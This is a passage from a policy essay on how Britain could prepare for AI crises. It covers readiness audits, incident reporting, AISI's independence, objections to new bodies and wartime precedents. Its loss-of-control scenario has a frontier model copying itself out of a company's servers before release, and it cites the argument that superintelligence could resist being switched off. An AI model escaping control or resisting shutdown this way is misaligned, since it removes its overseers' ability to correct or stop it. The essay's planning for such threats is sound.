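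The auditors list capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". For each one, they ask which department would perform it, at what point in the timeline, and under which law. Some of these questions are basic, such as who would order a cloud company to switch off servers, but the business department and the Home Office might each think the other is responsible.

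The paper's scoring method starts with three yes-or-no questions about each capability: whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The method then uses three-point scales for how much the capability would help and how much it would harm other people. For example, shutting down every cloud server in Britain might stop the copies, but it would also take hospitals offline.

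The office would add a score for what the department can do. In this example, 0 means no workable plan, 1 means an untested plan, and 2 means a successful test in the past year.

| Capability | Lead | Can the government improvise it? | What the auditors find | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the escape within a day | AISI | No | Companies have promised to call, but nobody has rehearsed it | 1 |
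| Order servers in Britain to shut down | Business department | No | Lawyers disagree about which law applies | 0 |
| Get servers abroad shut down | Foreign Office | No | There is a contact list, but no agreed procedure | 1 |
| Keep paying benefits | Work and pensions department | No | Staff paid 10,000 claimants using the backup system | 2 |

The copies in Britain would keep running because nobody could order the servers shut down, yet the average score of 1 out of 2 makes Britain look about half ready. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. The office should therefore publish the lowest score prominently and be wary of averages.

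The pilot also gives a rough idea of where to look first. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for dangerous concentrations of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. These figures come from the team's own judgements about a fifth of the capabilities on its list. But the pattern is plausible, since governments have dealt with outbreaks and hacking before.

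The office would publish the scores, the reasons for them and the name of the responsible minister. It could leave out details that would help an attacker and send those only to ministers and a small group of MPs with access to secret material. Mengesha and colleagues think a hostile state could work out most gaps in preparedness anyway. That is plausible for a missing legal power, but less so for a flaw in a particular payment system.

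**The minister should have to answer the auditors' findings.** The law could allow 60 days to accept each finding and set a date for fixing the problem, or to reject it and explain why. America's transport department has 90 days to answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The auditors should not be able to order spending, because ministers have to weigh a backup system against other things voters want, such as shorter hospital waiting lists.

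A year later the auditors could follow up by arriving unannounced and asking the business department to draft a shutdown order in two hours. They would also need to replace old scenarios, because American planners kept using theirs long after the main threats had changed.

Every scenario in the paper's library fits at least two of the five futures that the Government Office for Science published for 2030. This partly answers the complaint departments will make that some scenarios are fanciful. The team calls this comparison a first pass, and the scenarios fit the futures with fast AI progress better than those with slow progress.

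Britain also has a process that could easily include AI scenarios. In 2026, the National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for flaws in the assessment. The Cabinet Office ran it with help from the Government Office for Science. But the Cabinet Office now contains both the AI Taskforce and AISI, so it would be assessing its own staff's work.

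### Information from companies and intelligence agencies

The government holds almost all the information the OBR needs. But in the scenario above, engineers at a company, probably in California, would be the first to know, so a British law giving an office access to government information would not help it.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a reporting system for the United States based on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a serious threat. For example, the company might claim that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training break into a realistic computer system. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident,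 even if nobody came to harm, and the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours.

The agency could then examine the model and require other companies to fix the same weakness. Ortega's definition of an incident is good because it includes near misses and leaves the company less room to argue afterwards about what it should have reported. However, the proposal covers only models that the public can use. Ortega notes that companies could also write such cases for models they use internally, and a preparedness office would want them to, because the model in the example escapes before its release.

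The office would not need all of the agency's powers. It would need incident reports and test results to keep its scenarios realistic, but another body could give companies orders. In American aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules, so the investigators are free to conclude that the rules were bad.

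Urgent information also has to reach the right person quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, the system cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She suggests adapting it for reports of dangerous AI capabilities. An auditor could easily test a British version by sending a practice warning on a Sunday night.

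Intelligence agencies pose a different problem, because the office could see their information but not publish it. If it learned that a foreign state had stolen a powerful model, making a cyberattack more likely, it might have to give departments low scores without saying why. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, has long had to work this way. It finished a report on Russian interference in March 2019 and sent it to Boris Johnson that October for clearance. He did not clear it before the December election, and the public did not see it until July 2020.

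A law could limit this power by letting the prime minister remove secret passages but requiring him to release the rest within, say, 30 days. The office should also be free to say that he has removed something.

The OBR comparison has another weakness. People find out within a year or two whether the OBR's borrowing forecast was right, which gives its staff a reason to be careful and a chance to learn. An AI office could be wrong about a department's preparedness for a decade without anyone noticing, unless it tests its judgements through realistic exercises.

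### AISI's independence

The obvious objection to a new office is that Britain already has AISI. Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* argues for AISI as a watchdog because it has a record of testing the latest models and no commercial conflicts of interest. It is hard to imagine a new office recruiting a better technical team.

But AISI mostly examines models, not whether the work and pensions department could pay people by other means. An auditor would also need to check whether AISI itself could learn of an escaped model.

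AISI has no Act of Parliament behind it, and ministers can easily change its remit. When it was founded, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed "social harms like bias and misinformation" among the risks it was to study. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. He said its work would not change. Concentrating on the gravest risks was probably sensible, but a later minister could narrow the remit again for worse reasons.

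Ministers have shown little interest in giving AISI more legal protection. When asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

AISI also reports to Parliament mostly through ministers. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed about its work. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked to meet AISI in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. The OBR's leaders, by contrast, routinely give evidence to MPs after a Budget.

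AISI's access to models also depends on goodwill, as the White House's request in September showed. Earlier that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that its "trusted relationships" let it test a range of important models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that Washington reversed its position in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan.

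AISI therefore relies on companies for models, and relied on a minister to get them back. It would be awkward for AISI to announce that a company had been careless or that the minister's preparations were poor. There's no evidence that it has softened a finding for either reason. But according to Mint, its staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements and discuss their worries in private. Outsiders would therefore have trouble telling whether a finding had been softened.

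The directors' letter of 29 November 2026 shows how publishing with permission differs from having a right to publish. According to 10 Downing Street, AISI released the letter because Andy Burnham asked it to. He deserves credit for that, but the letter also supported his plans to announce a cabinet committee and push for an international agreement. If the directors had written that his AI Taskforce was neglecting preparations for a crisis, he could have kept the letter private.

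The OBR has to publish its forecast whether or not the chancellor likes it, and its absence at a Budget would be obvious. AISI isn't expected to publish letters, so an unreleased one would go unnoticed. A duty to publish an assessment every six months would fix this and would need only a small addition to a bill. AISI's freedom to publish technical research is useful, but it doesn't replace a regular opinion on whether the country is ready.

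The National Audit Office (NAO) is a stronger candidate for auditing departments. It works for Parliament, its head serves a single ten-year term, and it has a legal right to see departments' records. It has also already produced findings very close to those an AI preparedness office would produce. In January 2025 it reported that checks on 58 critical government computer systems had found significant gaps in their defences. It also found that departments were using at least 228 outdated systems and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack.

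The NAO has few specialists in frontier AI, and it mostly looks at how departments have spent money rather than at possible future crises. It could borrow staff from AISI, as long as they did not audit AISI. A permanent AI team at the NAO would be less visible than an Office for Superintelligence, but could start much sooner.

### American and European proposals

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the American government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, and ran it as a single project. She focuses on how to make such a project less dangerous, though she doesn't argue for one, and she divides the checking among several groups.

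An audit team would check whether the project's safety rules worked and whether staff followed them. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each new stage of training. A Geopolitics Division would track other countries' progress and plan for events such as model theft or the threat of a military attack. A board of technical experts would have the power to stop the project from training a new model.

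Hastings-Woodhouse wants the people who estimate the risks to be separate from those who manage them, because managers under pressure to beat a rival country may persuade themselves that the danger is low. In 1983 America's National Research Council drew a similar distinction for hazardous chemicals but did not recommend separate staff, fearing that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests weekly meetings between the teams. A British office could copy the separation, but it should leave the Geopolitics Division's work to the National Security Council's officials, because an office set up to publish its findings is poorly suited to planning secret negotiations.

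She also describes a good model for the duty to reply, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons sites. The board has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. The energy department must give the board access to the sites and answer its recommendations, though the department can reject them. The department tried to restrict the board's access in 2018, and Congress strengthened the law the following year.

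American senators have introduced two bills to create something closer to AISI with legal powers. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four others proposed the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the commerce department to assess whether frontier models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the energy department and fine companies at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without taking part. That bill will also lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027.

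The next Congress may be friendlier. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November 2026. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but overriding Donald Trump's veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees signs that a requirement to report incidents to Congress might get that many votes. Such a requirement would give any future auditor much of the information it needs.

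Neither bill provides for an audit of the government's readiness. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could do one without a new law, although Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that it has enough technical expertise. The office is also better protected from the president than an auditor inside an agency. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, in January 2025, during his first week back in office. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

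RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* recommends that the president of the European Commission ask for a single AGI Preparedness Report, with the authority and urgency of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. This would be quicker than setting up an office because a report needs no legislation, and a well-known author can get more attention from leaders than a routine audit can. But a year after Draghi's report, the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, counted only about a tenth of his recommendations as fully carried out. A permanent office could check progress on the remaining recommendations every year.

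## The case against creating new bodies

Some people who worry about advanced AI, and others who mostly welcome it, think governments should not create new bodies to deal with it. They would rather governments relied on existing regulators, passed laws, avoided the expense of another reorganisation, or interfered less with the industry. Some of these arguments conflict with each other.

### Leaving AI to existing regulators

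Members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence twice in the last week of January 2026, and ministers gave much the same answer both times. Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister for business and technology, said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use because they were "best placed to understand the risks and the context" in their own sectors (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

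The argument depends on how varied the uses of AI are. A hospital's system for reading scans might miss tumours, while a bank's system for approving loans might turn people down because of where they live. The medicines regulator already knows how to assess a medical device and can take a bad one off the market. The Financial Conduct Authority knows how lenders behave and can fine them. A new AI body would know less about medical devices and lending, and might need years to catch up.

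The regulators had also started work on AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had published guidance on it, and the financial regulator had announced a review of how AI could change its industry. Westminster Brief reported that the medicines regulator was working on a "sandbox", where companies can try out AI medical devices under supervision.

Opposition to a new AI regulator in Britain has persisted through several governments. In 2020 an official committee on standards in public life concluded that Britain "does not need a new AI regulator", according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. In May 2024 a Commons committee agreed that working through existing regulators was right, but worried that they had too little money compared with AI developers, Professional Security's *MPs on AI* reported. In June 2026 Lord Harper,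 a former Conservative minister, told peers that he opposed a single AI regulator and wanted the existing ones to adopt shared principles (Hansard, 2026).

Supporters of new bodies can reply that AI expertise is scarcer than expertise in hospitals or banks. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. If each hired eight frontier AI specialists, the total would be about the size of AISI's entire staff. It makes more sense to keep most of those specialists in one place and lend them to regulators.

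Sector regulators also leave a gap before AI is put to use, because a model that copies itself out of a company's computers before release has not yet entered any regulator's sector. Preparing the state for emergencies isn't a regulator's job either. The medicines regulator can withdraw a faulty scanner, but it can't keep hospitals running during a cyberattack or decide which of two departments should pay for a backup system.

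One peer wanted an inquiry into the ethics of superintelligence like the one into human embryology that the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead in 1982, before much of the science was possible. The comparison also weakens the ministers' case against a new body. Doctors already had regulators, yet Warnock's committee recommended a specialist licensing body in 1984. Medical organisations set up a voluntary one the next year, which is roughly the stage AISI has reached, and Parliament replaced it in 1990 with a statutory authority that still licenses clinics and research.

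People who run existing bodies also have self-interested reasons to defend them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders in Congress lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. British regulators may well be right about their expertise, but they would presumably prefer more money for themselves to a new competitor either way.

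The ministers' argument is strongest against a single regulator, a large AI department, or a taskforce that can overrule specialists. It is weak against a cabinet committee, which leaves decisions about hospitals with the health department, or against auditors who check whether that department is ready. It even supports Ed de Minckwitz's idea of putting AI ministers inside the departments with expertise in each field.

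### Law before machinery

If Andy Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee decided that AISI must test every frontier model before its release, the decision would bind every minister, but a company in California could ignore it. Burnham could ask the company to comply, threaten to legislate, or refuse to buy its products, but no British law gives him the power to order it to hand over the model.

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers from several parties, called for an AI bill in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee complained that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop companies from releasing them. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said that no country had laws on AI that were "fit for purpose".

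The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single, independent regulator that could test AI systems, order dangerous ones off the market, and punish companies that break its codes of practice. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, which would get its own legal basis. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The law would also ban some uses of AI, and the development of any AI that might evade human control.

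Labour ministers once agreed with part of this. In an earlier reply to MPs, the government said that AI needed its own legislation and that it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In January 2026 a Liberal Democrat peer complained that the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft bill in the 18 months since the election.

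The Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced his own AI bill in 2023. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) wrote that a "wait and see, voluntary" approach covering only some fields "can no longer be accepted".

**Ministers want many specialist regulators to keep their authority, while the human rights committee wants to give much of it to one new body.** The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator covering every sector could lack specialist knowledge of how, say, hospitals and law firms use AI.

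As a compromise, Parliament could leave hospitals and banks to their existing regulators and give one body authority over the few companies that build frontier models. Many of the tests those models need, such as checking whether they can break into computers, are the same whichever industry buys the models. Labour's manifesto promised something similar, with binding rules only for companies developing the most powerful models.

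The committee's real objection is to bodies without legal powers, since it wants to create one that has them. American reformers take the same view. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the commerce department and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of any advanced model.

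Supporters of a committee or taskforce can reasonably reply that a law would leave much of the work undone. Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British users, but it would struggle to control what an American company does with an unreleased one in California. Criminals who attack a government department will ignore the law, so the department still needs a working backup.

How government is organised can also affect whether a law is passed at all. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham's new committee could settle that disagreement, so it may be the quickest route to a bill, if he wants one.

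Lack of legal power is a serious problem for any committee, minister or taskforce that is supposed to control companies. It matters less if the job is to prepare the state, because Burnham can already press his own ministers to do that. An independent office backed by an Act largely avoids this problem, as long as Parliament gives it a right to information from companies as well as departments.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

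Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, wrote RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* in 2026 as he retired from the Lords. He argues that Britain should outlaw the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

Browne spent much of his career on nuclear weapons. He writes that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. AI scientists can't offer similar reassurance, Browne says, because they know of no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people. He also thinks a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could copy itself, improve itself and resist being switched off.

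If Browne is right, prevention matters far more than preparation. Being able to pay benefits by hand for a month would help a government very little against an AI that nobody can control. Browne thinks AISI is important, but says an institute that tests models voluntarily "cannot defend us" against superintelligence.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September 2026 to support a ban proposed by Sobel, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Because Sobel has a role in both, the campaign for a ban and the human rights committee's report are not entirely independent evidence of opinion in Parliament. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

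A ban on superintelligence would have to define what it prohibits, but models improve gradually and nobody knows in advance which one will be superintelligent. The law would probably have to limit something officials can measure instead, such as the computing power used in training or a model's score on dangerous tasks. Someone would have to inspect data centres, run the tests, and lower the computing limit as developers learned to build equally capable models with less. A serious ban would therefore need an institution much like AISI, with a legal right of entry.

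Browne thinks governments could agree on a ban because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. But a government that expects to control superintelligence, or fears that a rival is about to build it, may disagree. A ban in Britain alone would matter more than one in most countries because Google DeepMind is based in London, though the company could move the work abroad.

Browne's argument undermines every design for a new body if ministers treat preparation as a substitute for prevention. But it isn't a reason to skip preparation, because a country that wanted a worldwide ban would still need people to negotiate it and a plan in case it failed.

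### What reorganisation costs

Even people who want the government to do more about AI may doubt that reorganising departments is a good way to do it. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, accepts that such changes are sometimes necessary but found them "usually poorly managed" and "always costly". Its *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010) estimated that a wholly new department costs at least £15 million in its first year, just for the extra staff and buildings that a new team of ministers needs.

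Lost work can cost more. In 2019 the institute assumed that a fifth of staff would be 20% less productive for ten months, according to Civil Service World journalist Jim Dunton. That is 0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12, or about 3.3% of the department's work for a year. On that assumption, a department with 5,000 staff who cost £60,000 each would lose about £10 million worth of work.

The Institute for Government's highest estimate for lost productivity was £34 million. Its *Creating and dismantling government departments* adds this to the £15 million set-up cost, for a total of £49 million. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, instead gives £34 million as the total, including £19 million of lost productivity. The institute's own page is probably more reliable. The institute also complained that the Treasury refuses to provide extra money, so officials waste time looking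 for relatively small sums.

Mergers can be much more expensive when they combine staff on different pay. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost about £170 million, mainly because its employees got a more generous pay settlement, according to the institute's explainer, *Machinery of Government changes*. The merger of the foreign and overseas aid departments in 2020 cost at least £24.7 million, and turnover in one grade of managers nearly doubled, according to Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*.

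New departments also need time to settle. A senior official told the institute that the business and energy department created in 2016 took about two years to work properly as a single organisation. DSIT existed for three years and five months before Burnham abolished it. If it took as long to settle, it had about 17 months of normal work.

Burnham's July 2026 changes presumably have similar costs. If the disruption lasts ten months, it will end around May 2027, so some AI officials were probably still adjusting when attackers hit the work and pensions department in November. The disruption is a good reason not to move them again soon.

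Most of these costs do not apply to a committee, and a small office can avoid some of them.

| Cost | AI department | Taskforce or independent office | Cabinet committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and computer systems | High | Low if it shares a department's, higher if it must be independent | None |
| Pay | High if it merges staff on different pay scales | Higher salaries for a few specialists | None |
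| Lost productivity | Affects thousands of staff | Affects its own staff and the teams they leave | Officials' time spent on papers |
| Leaders' attention | High | Moderate | The main cost |

If ten departments each spent ten working days preparing for each monthly committee meeting, they would use 1,200 days a year. That is the work of five or six officials and probably costs less than £500,000. An office with 100 staff who cost £100,000 each would have a pay bill of £10 million a year. If they all worked at half speed for the first ten months, the loss would be about £4 million.

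Even a small independent office has the fixed costs of its own payroll, accounts and security. In The Guardian's *Labour’s new public bodies are likely to come at a high cost* (2024), the institute warned that creating a public body takes a lot of "time, budget and leadership focus". The government was then setting up or overhauling at least 17.

Britain also has a growing number of AI bodies. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd mentioned a sovereign AI unit and an AI and future of work unit, and Burnham has since added a taskforce and a cabinet committee. Each new body has to agree with the others on who does what, and a busy department may have to answer the same question several times.

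Advocates can fairly reply that even £49 million is small beside the autumn's AI funding package of more than £600 million, and tiny beside the cost of a serious crisis. But the money is easier to justify than the demand on officials' attention, since a new AI department would take up a year or more of it while AI is changing quickly. The objection is therefore strong against a department, weaker against a taskforce or independent office, and very weak against a committee.

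### Growth first

Donald Trump put the growth-first view bluntly when he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and clever president. According to the Associated Press, he sees AI as critical to global competition and as an engine for the American stock market. He did not explain how new institutions would do harm, but others have.

One worry is that safety officials are blamed for accidents but rarely for useful inventions that never appear. In 1974 Congress moved the regulation of nuclear power from the agency that also promoted it to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and supporters of nuclear power often blame it. Slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and the Three Mile Island accident also discouraged companies from building, so it is hard to say how much the commission contributed.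 An AI regulator would still have similar reasons to be cautious.

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues that if companies needed a licence to train an advanced model, small businesses and open-source developers would struggle to compete with the biggest companies. He argues that this would slow innovation that science and the American economy need. He also thinks that governments have limited attention and money, so work on superintelligence would crowd out work on problems that AI already causes, such as discrimination, job losses and loss of privacy. Unlike Trump, he wants governments to take these problems more seriously.

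Parts of his case look weaker now. He thought AI was mostly a continuation of older digital tools and would need new technical breakthroughs to keep improving at the same pace. Since then, METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, have risen from minutes to many hours. But his point about attention doesn't depend on slow progress.

The British argument is that a country without strong AI companies will have little say over how others build the technology. Baroness Lloyd told peers that Britain's "resilience and strategic advantage" depended on being competitive. Chatham House thought the benefits of cheap AI would be limited mainly by energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories. It wanted Burnham to identify and remove those constraints, and its three priorities for him did not include a new central body.

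Trump's record weakens his case against a new regulator. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise his administration's current approach, and his Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. American companies therefore face controls anyway, but no Act of Congress sets out what they can expect. A regulator with published tests and deadlines might delay them less than a president who can change the rules suddenly.

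Some supporters of regulation think it would help the industry. A Labour peer pointed out in January that many AI developers had asked for tighter controls, and said that a lack of regulation can hold back innovation when companies expect to be regulated later. In a September 2026 poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. After a serious accident, a government with no plan might respond to public concern by rushing through rules that did the industry much more damage than rules planned in advance.

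The growth objection is a good argument against a badly designed licensing system and the main argument against a ban. It hardly applies to an office that checks whether the state can pay benefits without its usual computers, because such checks don't delay anyone's model. Burnham's AI Taskforce should please people who raise the objection, since much of its job is to promote growth.

O'Shaughnessy's concern about attention applies to every design, because even a cheap committee takes up ministers' time. He also warns that when governments move AI into security meetings, they shut out the people who know most about its effects on civil rights and jobs. Burnham's committee will meet in private, so those people will need another way to reach it.

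## What wartime institutions show

People who want stronger central control of AI often appeal to war. Des Browne's RUSI article compares superintelligence with the first nuclear test. A campaign article in The Spectator Australia praises Winston Churchill's 1924 essay about future weapons for showing foresight that British governments have since lost.

The plans for new AI bodies mostly use peacetime models. Blair and Hague compared AI with the internal combustion engine and electricity. *Science and tech policy agenda*, which sets out their wider programme, cites the White House's science office and Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, as models. Policy Exchange's summary of de Minckwitz's plan names no wartime body, and no well-known proposal for an AI body appears to cite the Committee of Imperial Defence or its War Book. The comparison with wartime institutions therefore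 comes from outside the plans, but it is useful because Britain tried several of these designs under pressure.

### The Committee of Imperial Defence

After the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 went badly for Britain, the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, concluded that the army and navy had to plan together. In December 1902 he turned a dormant cabinet committee into the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers sat with the professional heads of both services. He became its chair in 1903, and it gained a permanent secretariat in 1904, according to d'Ombrain's *The Evolution of British Defence Strategy 1904-1914* (1965).

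The Committee could advise but not command. In 1908 and 1909 it rejected a naval plan for landings in the Baltic. The navy still proposed Baltic landings again in August 1911, when Britain and France were close to war with Germany over Morocco, as Strachan recounts in *Pre-war Military Planning (Great Britain)* (2018). This alarmed the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, who put Churchill in charge of the Admiralty and told him to create a planning staff. The new staff did little good because it had no seat on the board that ran the navy, and Britain went to war in 1914 without a settled naval plan.

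D'Ombrain concludes that the Committee of Imperial Defence never became the centre of strategic planning and ended up as another rival to the departments it was meant to coordinate. It also spent much of its early effort on how to defend India against Russia, which fought on Britain's side in 1914.

The Committee of Imperial Defence did its best work on a modest task, planning for the outbreak of war. Maurice Hankey, a marine officer who became the committee's secretary, wanted to know what each department would have to do when war broke out. A group of officials worked on this from 1911, and The National Archives' *Committee of Imperial Defence, Committee on the Co-ordination of Departmental Action* lists the War Books they produced from 1912. The War Book set out what each department had to do and who had to start it. For example, the foreign secretary had to advise the cabinet when precautions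 were necessary. Officials drafted telegrams and legal orders in advance, so that in a crisis somebody only had to sign and send them.

On 29 July 1914 the British cabinet agreed to begin what the War Book called the Precautionary Period. By half past three that afternoon the last warning telegram had gone out and the army was recalling troops from leave, according to History Today's *Spying for the Kaiser*. A few hours after Britain declared war on 4 August, a British ship cut Germany's telegraph cables in the Channel.

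The War Book succeeded partly because departments kept their powers. They only had to write down what they would do and let the secretariat check that their plans fitted together. Hankey also revised it every year. But it covered the outbreak of war much better than the war itself. Ministers had not approved the army's deployment to France before the war began, and nobody had worked out how to make enough shells for several years of fighting.

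Another weakness of the 1939 edition was the assumption that officials who had never seen it could carry it out. Ronald Wells, who worked on the Home Office's volume, later called that assumption "fallacious", according to *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026). Ministers also needed to know how the measures depended on one another, which they could not learn in a few days. During the Cold War, each department had to keep its own war book, and officials rehearsed the cabinet's discussions in an exercise called Felstead, according to The National Archives.

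Britain stopped maintaining a War Book in 2004. The head of the armed forces, Sir Richard Knighton, confirmed in April 2026 that the government was writing a new one. An AI chapter would be an obvious addition. According to *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, February 2026), China was then the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

### Lloyd George's War Cabinet

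Asquith's cabinet had 23 members by 1916. He used smaller committees to run the war, but the full cabinet could reopen their decisions. The cabinet also kept no minutes, so ministers could leave a meeting with different ideas of what they had agreed.

David Lloyd George replaced Asquith as prime minister in December 1916 and put a War Cabinet of five in charge of the war. Only one of them, the chancellor Andrew Bonar Law, ran a large department. The others could spend most of their time on the war and had no departmental interests to defend. Departmental ministers attended only when their work was being discussed. The War Cabinet met more than 300 times in 1917, and its decisions bound the whole government.

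Hankey ran the first cabinet secretariat. His staff circulated an agenda, recorded each decision and sent it to the department that had to act, so a minister could no longer claim to have misunderstood a decision.

The War Cabinet clearly made decisions faster, but it is harder to say whether it made better ones. In April 1917 German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and the Admiralty had long resisted making merchant ships sail in convoys with naval escorts. It approved a trial on 27 April, three days before Lloyd George made the visit that he later claimed had forced it to change its mind. The Admiralty knew that he was coming, so his pressure may have helped, but naval officers had also found that they needed far fewer escorts than they had thought.

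That summer the War Cabinet had to decide whether to let Sir Douglas Haig attack in Flanders. Lloyd George doubted that the plan would work, and a committee of ministers questioned Haig for days, but they let him go ahead. Britain and its empire suffered about 250,000 casualties in the battle, usually known as Passchendaele, and gained a few miles of ground. The War Cabinet had the authority to stop the attack, but the government's official military adviser backed it, and Lloyd George feared that Conservative MPs would side with the generals. Power was concentrated in a few people, but they still had no expert opinion they trusted more than Haig's.

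Lloyd George also set up new bodies outside the War Cabinet, with mixed results. The shipping ministry could requisition merchant ships and soon controlled most of the ocean-going fleet. Neville Chamberlain, as director of national service, was supposed to find workers for essential industries, but he had only vague instructions and could not compel anyone to take a job. He resigned after eight months. The head of the shipping ministry and Chamberlain both had the prime minister's backing at the start, so their different powers probably explain much of the difference in results.

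Even five people proved too many, and from May 1918 Lloyd George, Lord Milner and the head of the army met in a smaller group called the X Committee, sometimes twice a day. Lloyd George went back to a full cabinet in 1919 but kept the secretariat, which became the Cabinet Office.

Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee can also bind ministers. But its members can't easily find as much time for the work as Lloyd George's colleagues had, unless Burnham appoints people who have no departments to run.

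### Sir Thomas Inskip

In March 1936 the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, created a Minister for Co-ordination of Defence. Many people expected him to choose Churchill, who had led the campaign for faster rearmament. Baldwin chose Sir Thomas Inskip, a lawyer with no military background, and critics mocked the appointment as cynical.

Inskip had a seat in cabinet and a handful of staff, but no department. The army, navy and air force each had a minister with a budget, and none of these ministers had to obey him. He could chair the Committee of Imperial Defence when the prime minister was away, use its secretariat, and ask difficult questions.

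Inskip was useful when people wanted someone to settle a dispute. The navy and the air force had argued for most of two decades about who should control the aircraft on aircraft carriers. In July 1937 he recommended that the navy should control them, and the cabinet agreed.

The cabinet also asked him to review the cost of rearmament, because the Treasury thought the services' plans were unaffordable. The Air Ministry wanted to deter Germany by threatening to bomb it, and proposed a force of 1,442 bombers and 532 fighters. Inskip disagreed, arguing in December 1937 that Germany would need a quick victory, whereas Britain could win a long war by drawing on its empire and overseas trade, provided it survived the opening attacks. The air force's first job was therefore to prevent a knockout blow, and fighters could do that at much lower cost than heavy bombers.

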